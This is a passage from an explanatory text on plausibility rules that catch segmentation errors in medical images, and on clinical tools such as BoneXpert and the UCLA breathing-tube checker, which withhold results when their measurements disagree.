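| Volume | Number of voxels times the volume of each | Spleen between 50 and 500 ml | A spleen enlarged by disease |
| Containment | Share of one mask's edge that another mask surrounds | Heart muscle all around the left ventricle | The slice nearest the valves, where the ring of muscle is open |
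| Order | Height of one centre relative to another | Adrenal gland above the kidney | A gland that lies beside the top of the kidney |
| Intensity | Average brightness inside the mask | Lung much darker than water | A lung full of fluid |
| Change over the heartbeat | Volumes at two moments | Both ventricles pump the same amount | A heart with a leaking valve |

To count the pieces in a mask, a program starts with one mask voxel and adds every mask voxel that touches it, then every mask voxel that touches those, until it finds no more. These voxels form one piece, and the program repeats the process with any that remain. The count depends on whether the program treats voxels that meet only at a corner as touching. A single stray voxel also adds as much to the count as a large stray region, so it is usually better to count only pieces above a minimum size.

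These rules can also catch mistakes in the software that prepares the image for the network. When Yamamoto's program sorted slices by a header field, scans from three of the four manufacturers came out upside down. Four other scans stored a filler value in the wrong number format. Reading that value literally turned the whole scan into air, and the only symptom was that the network returned empty masks. A rule about anatomical order would catch the upside-down scans, and a rule about presence would catch the empty masks.

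The last row of the table requires images from different moments, which an MRI scan can provide by recording a whole heartbeat as a short film. The stroke volume is the amount of blood a ventricle pumps in one beat, or its largest volume minus its smallest. Suppose a network's masks give largest and smallest volumes of 150 and 60 ml for the left ventricle and 160 and 100 ml for the right, so the stroke volumes are 90 and 60 ml. In a healthy heart the two ventricles pump the same blood one after the other, so their stroke volumes should be about equal. At least one of the four masks is therefore probably wrong, even if each looks normal by itself.

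In *An artificial intelligence tool for automated analysis*, a study of heart MRI, Mariscal-Harana, Asher and colleagues (2023) describe a program that outlines both ventricles and the heart muscle, then runs this comparison. The program also checks for empty slices between outlined ones, ventricles in the wrong position relative to the muscle, and regions disconnected from the heart. It repairs some errors automatically, such as by deleting an area of the stomach outlined as heart. It leaves distorted anatomy and large differences in stroke volume for a doctor to review.

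That division is sensible because no correct mask of the heart includes part of the stomach, while a difference in stroke volume can be a sign of disease. An automatic repair can create a new silent failure by deleting something real, so the program should at least record what it removed.

Mariscal-Harana and colleagues ran similar checks on the experts' masks before using them for training and testing, and four cardiologists reviewed the masks the checks flagged. The published accuracy (a median error below 8.4 ml for the volume of the left ventricle) is for the whole program, so it does not measure how much the rules contributed.

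### Where to set the limit

The simplest limit is a fixed number. Krishnaswamy and colleagues flagged every mask smaller than 5 ml, whatever the structure. They chose 5 ml because it is about the average volume of the adrenal gland, which they took to be the smallest organ in their data.

An average is a poor minimum because, if adrenal volumes are spread evenly around 5 ml, half of all healthy glands are smaller, and the rule rejects even a perfect mask of each one. If the standard deviation were 1.5 ml, a limit that rejects only 2.5% of healthy glands would be 5 − 1.96 × 1.5, or about 2.1 ml. For large organs, 5 ml is far too low, because a liver mask of 6 ml would pass. Krishnaswamy and colleagues suggest replacing the single limit with values from the literature for each structure.

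Sometimes correct and incorrect masks are so different that the exact limit hardly matters. Garcia-Henao, Bünger and colleagues (2026), in *MedSAM2-Anatomy*, outline hip and shoulder bones in two stages. TotalSegmentator, the organ-outlining program, finds each bone, and a second network uses the result to draw a better outline. If the scan cuts off the left thigh bone, TotalSegmentator may still return a sliver of it. The second network can then drift from this sliver to the right thigh bone and label it as the left one. To prevent this, the program skips a bone unless its first mask is at least 15% as large as the mask of the same bone on the other side:

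|M_a| ≥ 0.15 × |M_b|

Here M_a is the mask of the bone, M_b is the mask of its partner, and the bars give the number of voxels in each mask. The slivers measured between 0.03% and 4.7% of their partners, while complete pairs were nearly equal in size, so a limit of 10% or 30% would probably have worked just as well. The test is useless when the user asks for only one side or the partner's mask is empty, and it passes two bones that are both much too small. It would also be less safe for kidneys, because disease can shrink one kidney to a fraction of the other's size.

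Without such a clear gap, developers have to look at real failures. Molnar, Björnson and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-diabetes is associated with attenuation rather than volume of epicardial adipose tissue*, used a network to measure the fat around the heart on CT. A radiologist first reviewed 1,400 of its outlines and found eight failures, all with an obviously wrong shape. The researchers then wrote a rule to detect such shapes. Their program shrinks the heart's outline by 15 mm on every side, which breaks thin connections to stray regions. It keeps the largest piece, grows it by 35 mm, and measures how much of the original outline lies outside it.

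They used 400 more scans to help choose the limit, and the rule flagged all three failures in those scans. In the full study of 1,948 scans, it flagged 28, of which 13 needed correction. Fifteen false alarms in almost 2,000 scans is very good. The evidence that the rule misses few failures is much weaker, because a rule that catches only 40% of failures would still catch all three about once in 16 tries.

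Limits can also come from the masks themselves, if there are enough of them. Let Q1 be the volume that a quarter of the masks fall below, and Q3 the volume that three quarters fall below. The Tukey fences, named after the statistician John Tukey, are

lower fence = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

upper fence = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

If a quarter of kidney masks have volumes below 130 ml and three quarters have volumes below 180 ml, the fences are 55 and 255 ml. A few failed masks barely move the quartiles but could greatly change the average or standard deviation. If the volumes follow a bell curve, about 0.7% of correct masks fall outside the fences.

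*OpenBrain* (2026), a public collection of automatic masks for 35,838 brain MRI scans, uses volume fences as one of its seven checks. The scans come from 607 sources. Each source with at least 30 scans gets its own fences, and smaller sources share one set. Brain structures shrink with age, so fences shared by all sources might flag many correct masks in a study of old people. But if a network makes every volume from one scanner 10% too large, that source's fences also move up by 10% and don't catch the errors.

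The other six checks measure leaks outside the brain, fragments far from the rest of their structure, uneven brightness within a structure, and three kinds of disagreement among three networks. *OpenBrain* also reports several plausible rules that were tried and rejected. A difference between the left and right halves of the brain was a sign of error in some collections and of disease in others. A rule against small fragments penalised structures that really are thin, so the check for distant fragments replaced it.

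Instead of a limit for each check, *OpenBrain* gives a scan its rank among all the scans, from 0 for the least suspicious to 1 for the most suspicious. The overall risk R is the average of the seven ranks:

R = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_7) / 7

The method always marks the quarter of scans with the highest R as suspect, however many masks are actually wrong. Averaging can also hide a serious problem. A scan with the worst possible rank on one check and 0.4 on the other six has an R of 0.49, which is about average.

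The ranks do contain useful information. With all seven checks, the quarter of scans with the lowest risk in three other collections had Dice scores 1.3, 3.7 and 1.5 points (out of 100) above their collection's average, a mean gain of 2.2 points. With only the four checks that don't compare networks, the mean gain was 1.5. Experts drew the reference masks by hand only in the third collection.

### SimpleMind's graded rules

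With a fixed minimum of 60 ml, a kidney of 61 ml passes and one of 59 ml fails, although the difference is too small to matter. Graded membership instead assigns a confidence that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the volume increases.

SimpleMind, the software that removed the stray piece of kidney in the first section, works this way. Its developers describe one rule for recognising the abdomen on CT in *SimpleMind* (Choi, Wahi-Anwar and Brown, 2023). If A is the average area of a region's cross-section in square centimetres, the confidence that the region is the abdomen is

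c(A) = 0 if A is 100 or less

c(A) = (A − 100) / 400 if A is between 100 and 500

c(A) = 1 if A is 500 or more

An area of 300 cm² gives a confidence of 0.5. An expert can write such a rule in a text file, and the software can then adjust the numbers using examples.

The kidney rules apply to regions that a network has labelled as kidney. The software separates these regions, ignores those under 500 voxels, and tests the rest. According to Choi and colleagues, a left kidney should not be part of a bone, should lie 5 to 10 cm to the left of the spine, and should be at about the same height as the right kidney. The confidence for height is 1 if the kidneys' centres differ in height by no more than 30 mm, and falls to 0 at 100 mm. The confidence for volume rises from 0 at 0 ml to 1 at 150 ml.

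A region's overall confidence is the lowest of its confidences for the individual rules, as Brown, Wahi-Anwar and colleagues explain in *AI in Real-World Medical Imaging Using the SimpleMind Software Environment*. The table applies this to three invented regions, using only the rules for volume and height.

| Region | Volume | Difference in height | Confidence from volume | Confidence from height | Lowest |
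|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left kidney | 120 ml | 20 mm | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Piece of spleen | 60 ml | 65 mm | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Bladder full of contrast agent | 150 ml | 200 mm | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The software chooses the kidney. It would also choose the kidney if it used the average, but the bladder would score 0.50 and beat the piece of spleen. When the software uses the lowest value, a region can't make up for being in the wrong place by having the right size. The software can also reject every region and return nothing, which matters when the network has missed the kidney and found only wrong regions.

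The volume rule has its upper point near the size of an average kidney, much like the 5 ml limit for adrenal glands. This does little harm for a healthy kidney of 120 ml, which gets a confidence of 0.8 and is still the best candidate. But a kidney that disease has shrunk to 30 ml gets just 0.2, and the program could choose a piece of spleen instead.

Written knowledge can also be wrong. The published list of kidney facts gives an intensity of 300 to 2,000 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0), which is roughly the range of bone. Kidneys usually stay below 300 even with a contrast agent, so a program that enforced this range would reject most of them. A doctor who reads the list can spot the mistake, which would be impossible if it were hidden in a network's parameters.

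The published results of the kidney test contain another mistake. The 2023 paper gives an average Hausdorff distance of 46.4 mm with the rules and 30.7 mm without them, which would mean the rules made the masks worse, yet it calls the result a substantial improvement. The two figures were evidently swapped. In the original kidney study, with 53 test scans, the rules reduced the distance from 46.4 to 30.7 mm.

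The standard deviation fell from 55.8 to 17.6 mm, as expected if the rules removed very distant regions from a few scans. The Dice score hardly changed (0.878 without the rules and 0.881 with them), which is usual when the stray regions are small. An average distance of 30.7 mm is still large, so many of the masks must still have had serious errors. These averages also don't show how often the rules removed part of a real kidney.

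SimpleMind's prostate result is weaker evidence. The Dice score rose from 81.8% to 84.2% on ten MRI scans, but the improved version also used additional networks. The developers report the same 84.2% for the ten scans they used to tune the settings, so the gain on new scans is probably smaller.

### Four rules on 9.5 million masks

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested rules on a much larger scale. They had used TotalSegmentator to outline up to 104 structures in more than 125,000 chest CT scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study of lung cancer screening. This produced 9.5 million masks, far too many for experts to review. They applied four rules to all of them.

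| Rule | Structures that usually passed | Structures that often failed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty slice above and below | 34 of 104 passed in over 90% of masks, including the heart chambers and lung lobes | Structures near the ends of a chest scan |
| One piece | Heart chambers and aorta, over 98% | Portal and splenic veins, where only 13% passed |
| Correct side | 55 of 56 paired structures, over 95% | Almost none |
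| At least 5 ml | 60 of 104 passed in at least 90% of masks | Lowest two ribs and most vertebrae of the neck and lower back |

Many of these failures have causes other than the network, such as a chest scan that cuts off the kidneys. The rule about pieces flags 87% of masks of the portal and splenic veins, so a flag gives almost no information about whether a particular mask is unusually bad.

Without expert masks, the researchers could not count how many flags were right. They used symmetry as a substitute. The left and right ribs of a pair should have nearly the same volume, so the difference

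(left − right) / (left + right)

should be close to zero. For ribs of 11 and 9 ml it is 0.1. As the researchers applied one rule after another, the remaining pairs usually became more symmetrical. The first rule made a statistically significant difference for nine of the 12 pairs of ribs, and the second for 11. The minimum volume mattered for only three pairs, and the rule about sides for none, because TotalSegmentator rarely confuses left and right.

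This is reasonable evidence that the rules removed some bad masks, but it does not show how many. With so many scans, even a tiny change can be statistically significant. Removing correct masks of patients with uneven ribs would also make the remaining masks more symmetrical.

One of the scans that passed all four rules had part of a vertebra labelled as the 12th rib, and its mask of the 11th rib included part of the real 12th. Each of these masks could still meet the rules by being in one piece, on the correct side, larger than 5 ml and clear of the scan's edges. A rule about shape might help, since a rib is long and thin, but a rule about intensity would not, because vertebrae and ribs are both bone. Other masks of the 12th rib left out most of the bone but still exceeded 5 ml, and one badly outlined kidney also passed every rule.

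Newer models make similar mistakes. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) compared six segmentation models on 18 scans from four patients in the same trial. The models agreed closely on the lungs, but some produced impossible ribs or vertebrae. Five of the six learned from TotalSegmentator's training data, so they may agree even when they are wrong.

### How many flags mark real errors

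Yamamoto's dose study covered 40 CT scans, ten from each of four manufacturers, in which TotalSegmentator outlined 12 abdominal organs. A program computed a weighting factor for each organ from the strength of the X-ray beam at that organ's height. Another program checked the sides and order of the organs, compared their estimated masses with those of a standard healthy adult, and tested whether the weighting factors were plausible. It raised 28 flags in 14 scans.

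| Reason for the flag | Flags | What Yamamoto found |
|---|---|---|
| Organ mass far from the standard value | 15 | One failed mask, and several correct masks of large spleens |
| All the weights above or all below the scan's average | 10 | Normal when the scan also covers other parts of the body |
| Same weight for every organ | 2 | The beam's strength hardly changed across the abdomen |
| Adrenal gland not above the kidney | 1 | The two organs touched, and their centres were almost level |

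Only one flag led to a confirmed segmentation error, a left kidney mask with an estimated mass of 4.3 g, which is impossible for an adult. Twelve of the other flags were about the beam and could not have revealed a bad mask, so it is fairer to count one confirmed error in 16 flags about anatomy.

Yamamoto inspected only the organs furthest from their standard values, so most of the 15 flags for mass were not checked individually. The heaviest spleen was 671 g, 4.5 times the standard, and the next three were between three and four times the standard. All four were outlined correctly. Many of the patients had cancer, and enlarged spleens are common among such patients. Limits based on healthy adults were therefore bound to raise false alarms in this group, and a hospital should base its limits on patients like its own.

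The tiny kidney may not be the only segmentation failure among the 40 scans, though Yamamoto calls it that. The rules can find only gross errors, and there were no expert masks to compare the network's outlines with. The typical pancreas, for instance, measured 39% lighter than the standard. The network may have outlined it too tightly, but Yamamoto could not rule out other causes, such as real differences between patients.

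### Plausible mistakes and unusual patients

A mask can satisfy every rule and still be wrong enough to matter. An ellipsoidal kidney 11 cm long, 6 cm wide and 4.6 cm thick has a volume of 159 ml. If the network draws the edge 2 mm too far out all the way round, the mask's volume is 191 ml, an error of 20%. The mask is still in one piece, on the correct side, at the right height and of normal size. Tighter size limits would not help, because many healthy kidneys measure 191 ml.

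A rule can also reject a correct mask when the anatomy is unusual. For example, a rule that requires two kidneys fails when a patient has only one. In the scan described by Gupta and colleagues, TotalSegmentator marked a left kidney that did not exist. The rule would have accepted that mask and rejected a correct one.

Rules that compare two organs have a related weakness. SimpleMind checks the height of each kidney against the other. If the right kidney is missing and the network labels a piece of bowel as the right kidney, the real left kidney may get a low confidence score because it is at a different height from the bowel. Choi and colleagues designed the software to carry on when it can't find an organ, but that doesn't help when it mistakes something else for the missing organ.

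Some people are born with the heart on the right, and some of them have all their organs in mirror image. A rule that the heart must be on the left rejects correct masks for all of these patients, but it can still be worth having. Suppose a software fault mirrors one scan in 1,000, and one patient in 10,000 has mirrored organs. In 10,000 scans, the rule would raise about ten alarms for faulty images and one for a patient with unusual anatomy.

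The program cannot tell these two cases apart from the image alone, because a mirrored scan of an ordinary patient looks the same as a correct scan of a patient whose organs are mirrored. It should ask a person to check the medical record or an earlier scan. Flipping the image back automatically would be dangerous for the one patient in 11 whose scan was correct.

### Many rules and their exceptions

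False alarms add up quickly as the number of rules grows. If each of n rules wrongly flags a share f of correct outputs, and the rules fail independently, the share of patients with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If each rule has a false-alarm rate f of 1%, ten rules flag 10% of patients whose masks are all correct. TotalSegmentator outlines 104 structures, and one rule per structure would flag 65% of these patients. Using Tukey fences for those 104 rules, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% each, would flag 52%.

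In practice the rules are not independent. A very tall patient may have large lungs, a large liver and large kidneys, so several false alarms fall on the same person and fewer patients are flagged than if the rules were independent. With 104 rules, the share of patients flagged is still likely to be far too high. To keep it at 5% with independent rules, each rule could wrongly flag only about one correct mask in 2,000. Developers would need many thousands of correct masks to set such a limit reliably, and the limit would be so wide that it missed many errors.

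One way to reduce false alarms is to make rules conditional, so that each applies only where its fact should hold. A program should check for a bladder only if the scan reaches the pelvis, and for bright kidneys only if the patient received a contrast agent. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, five have a single kidney and the network misses a kidney in five others. A rule that every patient has two kidneys raises ten alarms, half of them false. If the program can read medical records that mention four of the five single kidneys, it can exempt those four patients and raise only six alarms, five of them real.

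A rule's condition has to come from a source other than the output being tested. If a program concludes from a mask showing one kidney that the patient has only one, the mask will always pass the rule. Records can also be incomplete, and every exception creates a new way to miss an error. A record that wrongly mentions kidney surgery would switch off the rule for a patient who has two kidneys.

A program may need information about both the scan and the patient to interpret an empty mask. Yamamoto's 40 scans should have produced 480 masks, but 25 were empty, including ten for the bladder and eight for the gallbladder. Yamamoto attributes all 25 to scans that did not reach the organ. That is likely for the bladder, but only one scan is described as missing the upper abdomen, where the gallbladder lies. Some of these patients may have had their gallbladders removed, a common operation, or the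 network may have missed the organ. A rule based only on where the scan begins and ends can't distinguish between these explanations.

A short list of conditional rules for the imaginary kidney tool could look like this. The limits are illustrative, and the hospital should test them on its own scans.

| Fact | Test | When it applies | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kidney has two ends | An empty slice above and below each mask | Always | Withhold the volume |
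| People have two kidneys | Two masks of at least 20 ml | The record mentions no missing or fused kidney | Show the scan to a radiologist |
| A kidney is in one piece | No second piece larger than 1 ml | Always | Show the piece and the volume without it |
| The liver is on the right | Centre of a liver mask from another program | The record mentions no mirrored organs | Withhold both volumes |
| Contrast agent brightens the kidneys | Average above 80 Hounsfield units | The header lists a contrast agent | Ask the radiographer what the patient received |
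| Adult kidneys change slowly | Less than 15% change in volume | A scan from the past year exists | Compare the two scans |

The fourth rule uses the liver because a flipped image still has one kidney on each side of the spine. The last rule might catch another patient's scan if that patient's kidneys are a different size. If a new reconstruction method added a few per cent to every volume, the masks would still pass all six rules. A mask that leaves out a large cyst would also pass, unless the mask from an earlier scan had included the cyst.

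## Two hospital systems that can refuse to answer

Doctors already use programs with built-in checks like the rules for the imaginary kidney tool in the last section. BoneXpert measures bone age from hand X-rays, and a program at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) checks the position of breathing tubes. Each program takes its measurement in more than one way and can withhold a result when the measurements are inconsistent.

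### How BoneXpert checks a hand

A hand X-ray shows 21 tubular bones, 19 in the palm and fingers plus the radius and ulna in the forearm. The same hormones control how all 21 mature, so they usually do so at a similar pace. BoneXpert estimates a bone age from each bone and averages the results. The network that gave bone ages for flowers and cars produced only one number per image, so there was no other estimate to compare it with.

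*Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* describes six checks. The first two remove individual bones, and the others reject the whole image.

1. The program drops a bone if its shape or density looks abnormal.
2. It drops a bone if its age is too far from the average of the tubular bones. The limit is 2.4 years above a bone age of 7, and falls in a straight line to 1.2 years at birth.
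3. It rejects the image if fewer than 8 bones remain.
4. It rejects the image as too sharp if a measure of edge steepness exceeds 13. X-rays on film average between 5 and 6.5, and higher values come from software that exaggerates edges.
5. It rejects the image as too blurred if the same measure is below 4.
6. It rejects the image if the bones of the palm and fingers have an average age above 17 for a boy or 15 for a girl and the program has dropped the radius. At that stage only the radius is still changing.

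Below a bone age of 7, the limit in the second check for an average age a is

limit = 1.2 + 1.2 × a / 7

In an invented X-ray of a young boy, a ring hides one bone and two fingertips are bent, so the first check leaves 18 bones. Seventeen of them have an average age of 5.1 years, but the middle bone of the little finger gives 7.5. The average of all 18 is 5.2 years, and at that age the program allows a bone to differ from the average by at most 2.1 years. The little-finger bone is 2.3 years above it, so the program drops that bone. In a ten-year-old, it would have kept a bone with the same gap. Seventeen bones remain, the sharpness is 5.8, and the rule about the radius doesn't apply at this age, so the program reports a bone age of 5.1 years. If the boy had made a fist and only seven bones had remained, it would have reported "hand not found".

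The second check compares each bone's age only with the average, so it can miss a hand whose bones fall into two age groups. Suppose 12 bones have an age of 8 years and the other nine have an age of 11. The average is 9.3, and all 21 bones pass because each is within about 1.7 years of it. BoneXpert prints the age of each bone on the image, so a radiologist could notice the problem, but a doctor who receives only the average could not.

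### What BoneXpert rejects and what it accepts

The developers ran BoneXpert on 14,036 hand X-rays from the competition that the flowers-and-cars network had won. It rejected 59 of them (0.4%) for having too few usable bones, because the bones were abnormal, the hand was badly placed or the image quality was poor. It also rejected 80 images as too sharp and four for not showing the radius, for a total of 143 (1.0%). The published rate of 0.4% leaves out these 84 images because hospitals can nearly eliminate such rejections by changing their image settings and including more of the forearm.

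The researchers looked for errors among accepted images in 8,250 X-rays from Tübingen, Germany, all of children with growth disorders. In 121 cases, BoneXpert and the original doctor's rating differed by more than 1.8 years. Three specialists rated these images again without seeing either result, and the researchers treated their average as the correct answer. BoneXpert was off by more than 1.5 years in six cases, compared with 72 for the original ratings.

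This is good evidence that BoneXpert makes fewer large errors than a single routine reading. It is weaker evidence for the checks, because the study doesn't report how wrong the program would have been on the images it rejected. Accurate measurement alone might explain most of the result. One of the study's authors works for Visiana, the company that makes BoneXpert, and the three specialists were also authors. BoneXpert had also been trained on both collections of images. This seems to have had little effect on its accuracy, since its typical error on the Tübingen images was 0.62 years when they were left out of training and 0.61 when they were included. But images used in training are a poor sample of those the program will receive from a new hospital.

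BoneXpert did much worse in an independent test. Minty, Mahomed and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method*, ran it on 260 X-rays from three hospitals in Johannesburg. It rejected six, including one that showed only the wrist and two with an object lying over the bones. Among the 254 it accepted, 31 results differed from the average of three human readers by more than 1.5 years, and a fourth reader rated those 31 X-rays again. BoneXpert differed from the fourth reader by more than 1.5 years in 18 cases, and the three-reader average did so in four. This result points in the opposite direction from the Tübingen study, though the comparison is not quite fair, because the average of three readers is harder to beat than a single routine reading and only one person set the right answer here.

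The likely reason is the carpals, the small bones of the wrist. BoneXpert reports their age separately and leaves it out of the main result, while the readers in Johannesburg seem to have given them a lot of weight. In 20 of the 24 disputed cases with a carpal age, that age was closer to the readers' average than BoneXpert's main result was. The ages estimated from the tubular bones were consistent enough to pass BoneXpert's check, but the result could still differ by years from what the local doctors would have written. This is the annotation shift described in the first section, and no check on the image can detect it.

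BoneXpert also has difficulty with abnormal bones. In *Deeplasia*, Rassmann, Keller and colleagues (2023) tested it on 702 X-rays, most of them from children with genetic disorders that affect growth. It rejected 11 of the 25 images of achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, and seven of the 30 images of pseudohypoparathyroidism, a hormonal disorder. A system with an overall rejection rate of 0.4% can therefore reject 44% of the images from one group of patients. The rejected images were harder to measure. The researchers' own program, also called Deeplasia, answered for all of them, but its average error was 9.4 months on those 18 images, compared with 5.9 months on the rest. BoneXpert was also less accurate on the achondroplasia images it accepted from children under five.

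BoneXpert can accept an image even when the hand is abnormal. The readers in Johannesburg noticed other abnormalities, such as fused carpals and extra fingers, in 22 images, and BoneXpert rejected only two of these. *A comprehensive validation study of the latest version of BoneXpert* warns that children with mild or moderate bone disorders may go unnoticed for this reason. False alarms appear to be rare. In *Automated Determination of Bone Age in a Modern Chinese Population*, an earlier version rejected 12 good-quality images out of about 6,000.

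Visiana's *BoneXpert Online*, the instructions for the web version, states that users "can safely assume" that any bone age the software assigns is valid. The results from Johannesburg don't support that much trust. Most radiologists seem to be more careful, since 83% of users in one survey still looked at the X-ray, mainly for signs of disease.

### The breathing-tube checker

Patients who cannot breathe unaided may need an endotracheal tube, which passes through the mouth into the windpipe. A tube placed too low can enter the airway of one lung and leave the other without air, while one placed too high can slip out. Doctors therefore take a chest X-ray to check where the tip lies relative to the carina, the point where the windpipe divides.

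Brown and colleagues built the UCLA checker with SimpleMind, the software whose written rules appeared in the last section. Neural networks mark the tube, the windpipe and the carina. A rule then defines a safe zone inside the windpipe, 3 to 7 cm above the carina. The tube passes if its tip lies in this zone and its path stays inside the windpipe.

An error in the carina's position moves the whole safe zone. Suppose the tip is only 2 cm above the carina, which is too low, but a network places the carina 2 cm below its true position. The tip then appears to be 4 cm above the carina, and the program accepts the tube's position. To prevent this, the program locates the carina twice, once directly with a network and once from the outline of the windpipe, whose lower end is where the carina should be. If the two positions don't match, the program reports that it cannot identify the carina.

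Between June 2021 and November 2022, intensive-care doctors at UCLA ordered 214 chest X-rays with this check. Each result arrived within three to four minutes and was later compared with the radiologist's report, which was taken as correct.

| | Tube misplaced or missing | Tube well placed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 21 | 29 |
| All-clear | 3 | 161 |

The positive predictive value is 21/50, or 42%, so more than half the alerts were false. The negative predictive value is 161/164, or 98%. The sensitivity is 21/24, or 88%, but with only 24 problem cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%. The three misplaced tubes to which the system gave an all-clear are silent failures.

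The negative predictive value of 98% is high partly because 190 of the 214 tubes were well placed, so a program that gave an all-clear for every X-ray would have scored 89%. The checker still usefully reduced the share of problem tubes among the all-clears from 11% to 1.8%. These figures may somewhat overstate the checker's performance, since the radiologists could see the program's markings on the image and had to state whether they agreed with them.

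Estimating the carina's position twice does not catch errors in locating the tip of the tube, and those errors can make the measured distance between the carina and the tip wrong. In an earlier test, the program found 271 tubes but located the tip accurately in only 233 of them.

### Why the earlier test gave other figures

That earlier test, reported in *Automated Endotracheal Tube Placement Check Using Semantically Embedded Deep Neural Networks* (2023), used 512 older X-rays and found a positive predictive value of 83%, twice the figure from daily use. The negative predictive value was again 98%. Radiology Business' *AI inspects endotracheal tube placement on chest X-rays* reports that among patients who had a tube, the positive and negative predictive values were 42% and 99%.

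The difference comes from 227 X-rays that showed no tube, where the message "Not Found" counted as a correct alert. Only an X-ray with a well-placed tube could produce a false alert, so all 55 false alerts came from the other 285. The remaining counts follow from this and the published percentages.

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Correct all-clears | Wrong all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a tube | 40 | 55 | 188 | 2 |
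| X-rays without a tube | 225 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All 512 X-rays | 265 | 55 | 188 | 4 |

Of the 265 correct alerts, 225 were for images with no tube. In daily use, doctors order the check for patients who should have a tube, so a hospital should expect a figure close to 42%.

The negative predictive value of 98% also means something different in each test. Only 243 of the 512 older X-rays showed a well-placed tube, so a program that always gave an all-clear would have scored 47% on them, compared with 89% in daily use.

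Before the earlier test, the researchers decided that the checker needed a positive predictive value above 30% and a negative predictive value above 95% to enter clinical trials. Setting targets in advance is good practice, but a minimum sensitivity would be safer than a minimum negative predictive value. In a ward where only 4% of tubes are misplaced, a program that always gave an all-clear would have a negative predictive value of 96% and a sensitivity of zero.

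### One alert for two different problems

The checker gives one of three messages. "Found" means the tip is in the safe zone, and "Not Found" means the program detected no tube. "Position Alert" means either that the tip is outside the zone or that the program could not locate the zone.

A misplaced tube needs moving, while a failed measurement means a doctor should examine the X-ray or take another one. The program detects which of the two has occurred, but its message doesn't include this. The doctor may be able to guess from the image, since the program normally draws the tube on it with the distance to the carina.

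Combining them also makes the test results harder to interpret. When the program cannot find the safe zone, its alert counts as correct if the tube happens to be misplaced and as false if the tube is well placed. Suppose that 20 of the 50 alerts meant "cannot tell", and that four of these 20 tubes were misplaced. The other 30 alerts would then include 17 correct ones, so a definite warning would be right 57% of the time. The program would have given a definite answer for 194 of the 214 X-rays, a coverage of 91%. The published counts are equally consistent with no refusals, in which case the coverage was 100% and a warning was right 42% of the time.

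The researchers accepted many false alerts because, in their view, these waste time and can tire staff but pose no direct risk to the patient. The lack of direct risk depends on a doctor looking at the X-ray before moving the tube. A separate "cannot tell" message would make that check more likely.

### Refusal by age

A program can also refuse every patient outside the group its maker intends it for. The French company Gleamer's bone-age program, which studies call BoneView or BoneAge, refuses children under three. It also gives no exact figure for a bone age of 17 or more, because the company doesn't want it used to decide whether someone is legally an adult.

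In *A critical comparative study of the performance of three AI-assisted programs*, Pape, Rosolowski and colleagues (2024) gave three products the same 306 hand X-rays. Human experts could read all the X-rays.

| Program | Grounds for refusal | X-rays refused |
|---|---|---|
| BoneXpert | Quality of the image and bones | 7 |
| BoneView | Child under 3 (35 cases) or bone age of 17 or more (27 cases) | 62 |
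| PANDA | None, but it warns if the child's age is outside its range | 0 |

BoneView's refusal rate of 20% is unusually high because the study included equal numbers of children of each age. In the age range that covers 90% of real examinations, the rate was 4.4%.

The right age limits depend on the product. PANDA's typical error was 0.65 years in the common age range and 0.75 over all ages, which implies about 0.9 outside the common range. For BoneXpert, the same calculation gives about 0.5 years outside the range, compared with 0.66 inside it. Limiting use to the common range would therefore screen out some poor results from PANDA but discard good ones from BoneXpert.

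With an age limit, a hospital knows in advance which patients the program will refuse. But the limit works only if the date of birth is correct, and it doesn't catch an unsuitable image from a child of the right age. A ten-year-old's elbow X-ray, like those that the flowers-and-cars network accepted, would be within the age limits of all these products. According to Pape and colleagues, BoneXpert was the only one of the three with a quality check for hand X-rays, and PANDA would in principle analyse even a chest X-ray. BoneView's upper limit also depends on the program's own estimate, so if the true bone age is 17.5 and the program estimates 16, it reports 16 as usual.

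Age limits also don't account for disease. In *Beyond chronological age*, Schön, Meißner and colleagues (2026) compared a recent version of Gleamer's program with radiologists' reports on 1,516 children, all within the program's age range. The two differed by an average of 4.1 months for children with orthopaedic conditions such as scoliosis, and by 6.6 to 6.7 months for those with hormonal or genetic disorders or cancer. For congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormonal disorder, the program came within six months of the radiologist in only 14 of 37 cases. Age may explain some of this, since the orthopaedic patients were about three years older than the others and the differences shrank with age. A maker that finds such a weakness could add the diagnosis to the declared limits, and the program could read it from the patient's record.

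### When agreement is worth something

A confidence score is usually a number without units, computed from the same features as the answer. A disagreement between two measurements is easier to interpret. If two estimates of the carina's position are 2 cm apart, they differ by half the height of the safe zone, and any doctor can see that this matters. With many measurements, a program can also discard a few bad ones and still give an answer, as BoneXpert did for the boy with the ring.

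This depends on the measurements having different errors. Suppose two estimates of the carina's position are each badly wrong in 50 of 1,000 X-rays. The table compares independent errors with errors that mostly share a cause, such as a poor image.

| X-rays out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only one estimate wrong | 95 | 20 |
| Both estimates wrong | 2 or 3 | 40 |

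The program raises a flag only when the two estimates disagree, so it misses most errors that both share, just as comparing networks missed the extra kidney that they agreed on. The program whose estimates share errors raises far fewer flags, so a hospital that looked only at the number of flags would judge it the better program.

The same problem limits what BoneXpert gains from using 21 bones. If each bone's age has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two bones have a correlation ρ, the typical error of the average of n bones is

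σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the estimates from 21 bones are each typically off by one year and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 0.22 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 0.72 years, and even an unlimited number of bones would only bring that down to 0.71. The shared part of the error shifts all the estimates together, so it doesn't show up as disagreement between them.

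In both systems, the outputs being compared can share errors. Choi and colleagues report that the tube checker's networks all learned from the same 1,488 X-rays. BoneXpert's estimates for the separate bones all rest on the same doctors' ratings. BoneXpert also uses different calculations for boys and girls over two, so entering the wrong sex would probably shift most of the estimates in the same direction. If someone uploads another child's X-ray, the estimates for all 21 bones may still agree perfectly.

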